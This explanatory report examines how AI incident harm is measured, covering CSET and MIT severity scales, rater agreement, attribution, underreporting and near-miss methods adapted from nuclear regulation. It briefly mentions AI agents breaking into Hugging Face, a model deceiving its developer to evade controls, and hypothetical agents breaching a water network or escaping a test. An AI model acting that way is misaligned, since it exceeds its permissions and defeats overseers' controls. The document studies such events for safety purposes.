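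The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has a stricter test of causation. Its framework, set out in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), requires that the harm would not have occurred without the AI's behaviour. The framework separates tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost income, from intangible harm, such as discrimination, because people disagree much more about intangible harm. For example, when a Scottish football club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, some people would call that a disappointment, and others would say it distressed the fans or the referee. The framework left severity to later work.

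The number of incidents is a poor guide to the amount of harm because it depends on how researchers group events. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) pools three incident databases and counts one harmful event or one continuous episode as one incident, but it counts similar harms by different actors separately. A government programme that wrongs thousands of families over several years is therefore one incident, while a thousand frauds by a thousand criminals are a thousand.

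### How databases rate severity

CSET researchers rated 100 incidents on an earlier scale, described in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*. They rated 46 negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate and 6 severe, with 16 unclear. "Severe" includes incidents in which a few people died or almost died, so a car that kills a pedestrian and one that just misses can get the same rating.

The MIT Risk Repository's AI Incident Tracker works on a larger scale. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the tracker covers 1,600 incidents. A language model reads the reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of mostly news stories, and rates each incident from negligible to catastrophic in 13 categories of harm. Ten categories come from CSET's work. The other three are psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to tell what is true) and child sexual exploitation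 and abuse.

Mylius (2025), who developed the tool, does not claim in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that a level in one category is as bad as the same level in another. The tracker therefore has no rule for comparing severity across categories, and anyone who averages its ratings or picks the highest one is supplying their own. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses a version of the data that is even easier to misuse, because adding up all its ratings could count the same harm more than once. Each incident has 30 ratings, with separate direct, indirect and inferred ratings for each of ten harms.

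### How reliable the ratings are

In 2025, spot checks suggested that the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two levels for about 20% of incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a more formal test. Two experts separately rated ten incidents for ten kinds of harm, then discussed their differences and agreed on final ratings. Eight language models rated the same incidents.

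The study measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. The size of each disagreement is squared, so a gap of two levels counts four times as much as a gap of one. The two experts' severity ratings had a kappa of only 0.31, so their disagreement was 69% of what chance would produce. Kappa can be low even when raters mostly agree, if nearly every rating is "negligible". Several models agreed with the final ratings at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other.

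That comparison favors the models because the experts wrote the final ratings together, so each expert probably agreed more with those ratings than with the other expert. A fairer test would compare how closely a model and a single expert each match the final ratings. The study also covered only ten kinds of harm, so it provides no evidence about the three newer categories.

Narrower questions seem easier to agree on. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), people and a language model assessed incidents involving injuries from autonomous vehicles. Average agreement (kappa) was 0.56 between two people and 0.69 between a person and the model. For chatbot incidents, the figures were 0.68 and 0.81. The paper calls this a sanity check because each topic had only a handful of pairs to compare.

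### Ranking without numbers

If severity levels give only an order, one option is to use only that order. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with 816 expert annotations of incidents from another public database, AIAAIC. It ranks nine groups of affected people by severity, from artists (1) to the general public (9), and calculates how often each category of harm affects each group. A category scores higher if it mostly affects groups ranked as more severe.

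Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85. Physical and psychological harm both scored 0.73, and financial harm scored lowest, at 0.51. Political and economic harm came first largely because the chosen order puts the government and the general public at the top, above vulnerable groups. The ranking also depends on who suffered rather than how badly, so an injury counts the same as a death if the victims belong to the same group.

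The method also uses more than the order. For nine groups, the formula simplifies to

score = (average rank − 0.5) ÷ 9,

and averaging ranks treats every step between groups as equal. Suppose one category always harms vulnerable groups (7), and another harms workers (5) half of the time and the general public (9) the other half. Both score 0.72, although the order alone can't show whether they are equally bad.

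Vei and colleagues found that the ranking of categories barely changed when they swapped neighbouring groups up to five times. This is a mild test, because the score for political harm can range from 0.13 to 0.86 depending on how the groups are ordered. The method would be more useful if people agreed on that order, but the order is most of what they dispute.

### Testing a scale on ten incidents

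Gomez and colleagues designed rules for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. The rules include a test for severity level 4 or 5 on the MIT scale. In a trial on ten cases, five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action.

Two cases showed gaps in the scale. In one, users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The other was psychological harm to people who talk to chatbots. Both reached level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none, because the scale's descriptions did not properly cover distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity, and it had no way to combine categories. The tracker's newer category for psychological harm partly fills this gap.

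The rules still escalated both cases after the assessors grouped many small harms and judged the total to be severe. That judgement is reasonable, but the written levels didn't support it. The same team designed the rules, chose the cases and did the scoring, so other assessors might get different results.

The scale also did not adjust for who was harmed. A sexualised image of a child got the same severity as one of an adult, and a chatbot that encouraged a delusion got the same severity whether or not the user had psychosis. Gomez and colleagues propose raising the severity for vulnerable victims but do not say by how much.

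### Four incidents, three rankings

Four well-known cases show how much the scoring method matters.

- In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona.
- In 2024, criminals used deepfakes of senior staff on a video call to trick an employee of the engineering firm Arup into transferring about $25 million.
- The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, using a risk model that treated a second nationality as a warning sign.
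- In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

We value the Dutch scandal at €780 million, or about $900 million at $1.15 to the euro, by multiplying the common estimate of 26,000 wrongly accused parents by the €30,000 that the government offered each of them. We assume the Hugging Face intrusion cost $5 million. We value the death at $14.2 million, the US value of a statistical life. The second column uses the five levels that MIT FutureTech gave to the experts in its survey.

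| Incident | Highest category | Money total | EU "serious incident"? | Over 50 casualties or $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber death | 3 | $14.2 million | Yes | No |
| Arup fraud | 3 | $25 million | Unclear | No |
| Dutch benefits scandal | 4 | $900 million | Yes | No |
| Hugging Face intrusion | 3 | $5 million | Unclear | No |

Ranking the incidents by highest category puts the scandal first and ties the other three, because one death and a $25 million loss are both level 3. Ranking them by money puts the fraud above the death, unless a death is valued at more than $25 million. At HSE's figure of about $2.9 million, the death would rank last. The EU definition puts the death above the fraud, because any death qualifies whereas stolen money must amount to "serious harm to property".

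The Dutch scandal ranks first by category only because of its financial loss. Without that loss, all four incidents would tie, because the discrimination and rights violations are level 3, which covers rights violations "affecting thousands". The $900 million is also a poor measure of the discrimination, because it is the amount the government chose to pay. Saeri and colleagues ask how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression, which their scale puts at level 3, the same level as 1–99 deaths.

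None of the four incidents reaches the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion used in California and New York. However, California's SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. If the agents did that, the intrusion with the smallest dollar total could be the only one of the four that counts as critical under the law.

### How much of the harm AI caused

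The table attributes all of the harm to AI. Hoffmann and Frase would exclude the 2017 crash of a driverless train in Delhi, because staff had failed to set its brakes, but they count the Uber death, because the car's software struggled to recognise a jaywalker as a pedestrian. Yet the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's human operator was distracted by a phone. If either working software or an attentive operator could have saved the pedestrian, both failures were necessary for the death, and both meet CSET's test.

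How to divide the harm depends on what the figure is for. Either fixing the software or monitoring operators better would have prevented the death, so someone deciding whether to do either one should count the full $14.2 million. But adding up the figures for all causes would then count the death twice. One way to avoid this is to use the Shapley value from game theory, which averages how much harm each cause adds over every order in which the causes could be introduced. With two causes that are both necessary, each gets half, or $7.1 million.

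Fraud needs a different calculation, because criminals might have succeeded without AI. If *p*₁ is the chance of success with AI and *p*₀ is the chance without it, AI's share of the harm is

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) ÷ *p*₁.

Suppose a fake video call works 20% of the time and an ordinary fake email works 5% of the time (*p*₀). AI then accounts for 75% of Arup's loss, or about $19 million. Nobody can observe *p*₀ for a single fraud, but police could estimate it by comparing many attempts with and without deepfakes.

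AI's share of the Dutch scandal is harder to estimate, because officials decided how to treat the families that the model had flagged. Ranking the scandal above the Arup fraud doesn't require a precise estimate, though, because even 3% of the harm would be $27 million, more than the whole Arup loss.

CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* sorts incidents by how the harm came about, with categories including deliberate misuse, attacks on AI systems, AI failures and failures of human oversight. Recording the category as well as AI's share of the harm is useful because two incidents with the same share may need different remedies.

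### Incidents that nobody reports

The AI Incident Database relies on public reports. Hoffmann and Frase found in 2023 that more than 99% of its articles were in English. They expected the database to over-represent newsworthy harms and under-represent incidents that occur before deployment. A company that loses money to a deepfake also has good reason not to disclose the loss.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* explains that the number of recorded incidents depends on how widely people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how often people report the harm. If use doubles and the reporting rate rises from 10% to 15%, the count triples even though AI is no more dangerous.

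Researchers could correct for underreporting by dividing the number of reported incidents of each kind by the share that gets reported. Suppose a database has 9 deaths and 30 frauds of $50,000 each. At the US value of a statistical life, the deaths come to $128 million and the frauds to $1.5 million. If 90% of deaths but only 1% of frauds get reported, the true numbers are about 10 deaths and 3,000 frauds, worth $142 million and $150 million, so the frauds now have the larger total.

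The correction is uncertain because low reporting rates are the hardest to estimate. If the rate for fraud were 2%, the total would fall to $75 million and the deaths would rank first again. Victim surveys or insurers' records could narrow the range of plausible rates. Until then, a total from news reports is best treated as a lower limit on the harm, as the framework treats its own estimates.

### Harm that builds up without an event

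The tracker rates single incidents, so it leaves out harms that build up over many small events, such as job losses. In the version of the data with 1,498 incidents, only 24 were mainly about socioeconomic and environmental harm. That domain includes 6 of the 24 risks in the expert survey, so a register weighted by past incidents would give almost no weight to a quarter of the risks that experts were asked about.

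Rules that respond to each event also work poorly for harm from chatbots. OpenAI reported in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Gomez and colleagues call this a standing condition, meaning a harm that continues across a large population without a clear start or end. An event-based rule would respond to such a harm either constantly or never.

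One proposal is to copy banks, which measure their usual fraud losses and act when losses exceed a set tolerance. For chatbots, an unusual rise in the rate of harm would trigger a response. This would be good at detecting a faulty update, but it treats the usual level of harm as acceptable, so it would never trigger a response to a chatbot that had harmed people at the same rate since its launch.

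A register therefore also needs an estimate of the level of harm. The 500,000 can't serve as that estimate because many of those people would have been ill anyway. Suppose ChatGPT made 1 in 10 of them worse, and each lost 0.1 quality-adjusted life-years. The total loss would be 5,000 quality-adjusted life-years, worth £350 million at the Green Book's value. The 1 in 10 is invented, and finding the real figure would require comparing users with similar people who don't use chatbots, or randomly giving some users a safer version. Different companies would also have to measure the same thing before their figures could be added together. Anthropic has published figures on "disempowerment potential" in conversations with its model Claude, but although this measure overlaps with OpenAI's, the two can't be added.

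Small harms are easier to handle when they share a cause. EU rules already require financial companies to add up computer failures that have the same root cause. Under the same rule, thousands of sexualised images from one chatbot would count as a single large incident, while unrelated cases would be counted separately.

### Near misses

Hoffmann and Frase define a near miss as an event in which harm would have occurred without luck or an unusual intervention. Their example is a self-driving car that runs a red light and misses a pedestrian only because the pedestrian jumps out of the way. If the junction is empty, the same failure is a warning but not a near miss. In a real case, security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at level 2 or 3, but thought it could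 have reached 4 or 5.

A near miss should count as zero in a total of harm done, but it can still be strong evidence about future harm. Nuclear regulators have two ways to weigh near misses.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run its Accident Sequence Precursor programme since 1979. When something goes wrong at a reactor, analysts take the failures that happened as given and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, damaging the reactor core. If equipment was out of order but no accident started, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event counts as a precursor if the probability is at least about 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid,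 leaving only a thin inner lining. Nobody was hurt, but the commission put the added probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

The same calculation would work for AI if the numbers existed. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a water company's network, and 1,000 people would die if two more safeguards failed. If the first fails 1 time in 20, the second fails 1 time in 50, and the failures are independent, the probability of disaster is 1 in 1,000 and the near miss counts as one expected death. If the second safeguard instead fails half the time when the first has failed, the probability is 1 in 40 and the near miss counts as 25 expected deaths.

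Analysts can also add up the probabilities that near misses would have become disasters. Forty near misses, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a disaster, suggest an average of 0.04 disasters over the same period, which is more informative than a record of no disasters. But adding that figure to a separate forecast of the same disasters would count the risk twice.

The International Nuclear Event Scale needs less data. It rates events from 0 to 7 by their effect on people and the environment, damage to the barriers that contain radiation, and how far they weakened a plant's defences. The highest of the three ratings applies. An event that only weakened defences can reach level 3 at most. For many facilities other than working power reactors, the rating for weakened defences starts from the number of independent safeguards left and the worst outcome if they had all failed.

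| Safeguards left | Worst outcome at level 5–7 | Worst outcome at level 3–4 | Worst outcome at level 1–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

An AI version could use a similar table. If an agent escaped from a test and two safeguards stood between it and a catastrophe, the event would be level 2. If investigators then found that both safeguards relied on the same password, they would count as one and the event would be level 3. Counting safeguards is crude because it treats weak and strong ones alike, but it is more realistic for AI today than calculating a probability.

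Either method could change the ranking of the four incidents. Suppose the Hugging Face intrusion could have led to a $100 billion power failure. A probability of 1 in 5,000 would add $20 million to the intrusion's assumed cost of $5 million, tying it with the Arup fraud. A probability of 1 in 100 would put it above the Dutch scandal, and nobody has the data to choose between the two probabilities.

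To get the data, regulators would first have to define a severe outcome as clearly as nuclear regulators define core damage, for example an AI system running outside its developer's control for more than a day. Developers would then have to report events that did no harm and list which safeguards failed, which held and whether any shared a weakness. According to Gomez and colleagues, no binding AI rules yet require near-miss reports, and developers, who see most of these events first, have the least incentive to disclose them. Aviation deals with this by investigating near misses without assigning blame.

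Developers would also have to record how often each safeguard works, since a list of failures can't give a failure rate without the number of attempts. Even good records would go out of date faster than reactor records do. A reactor pump fails at about the same rate each year, but a new model may get past a safeguard that stopped the old one. Developers would therefore have to test the safeguards again for each model.
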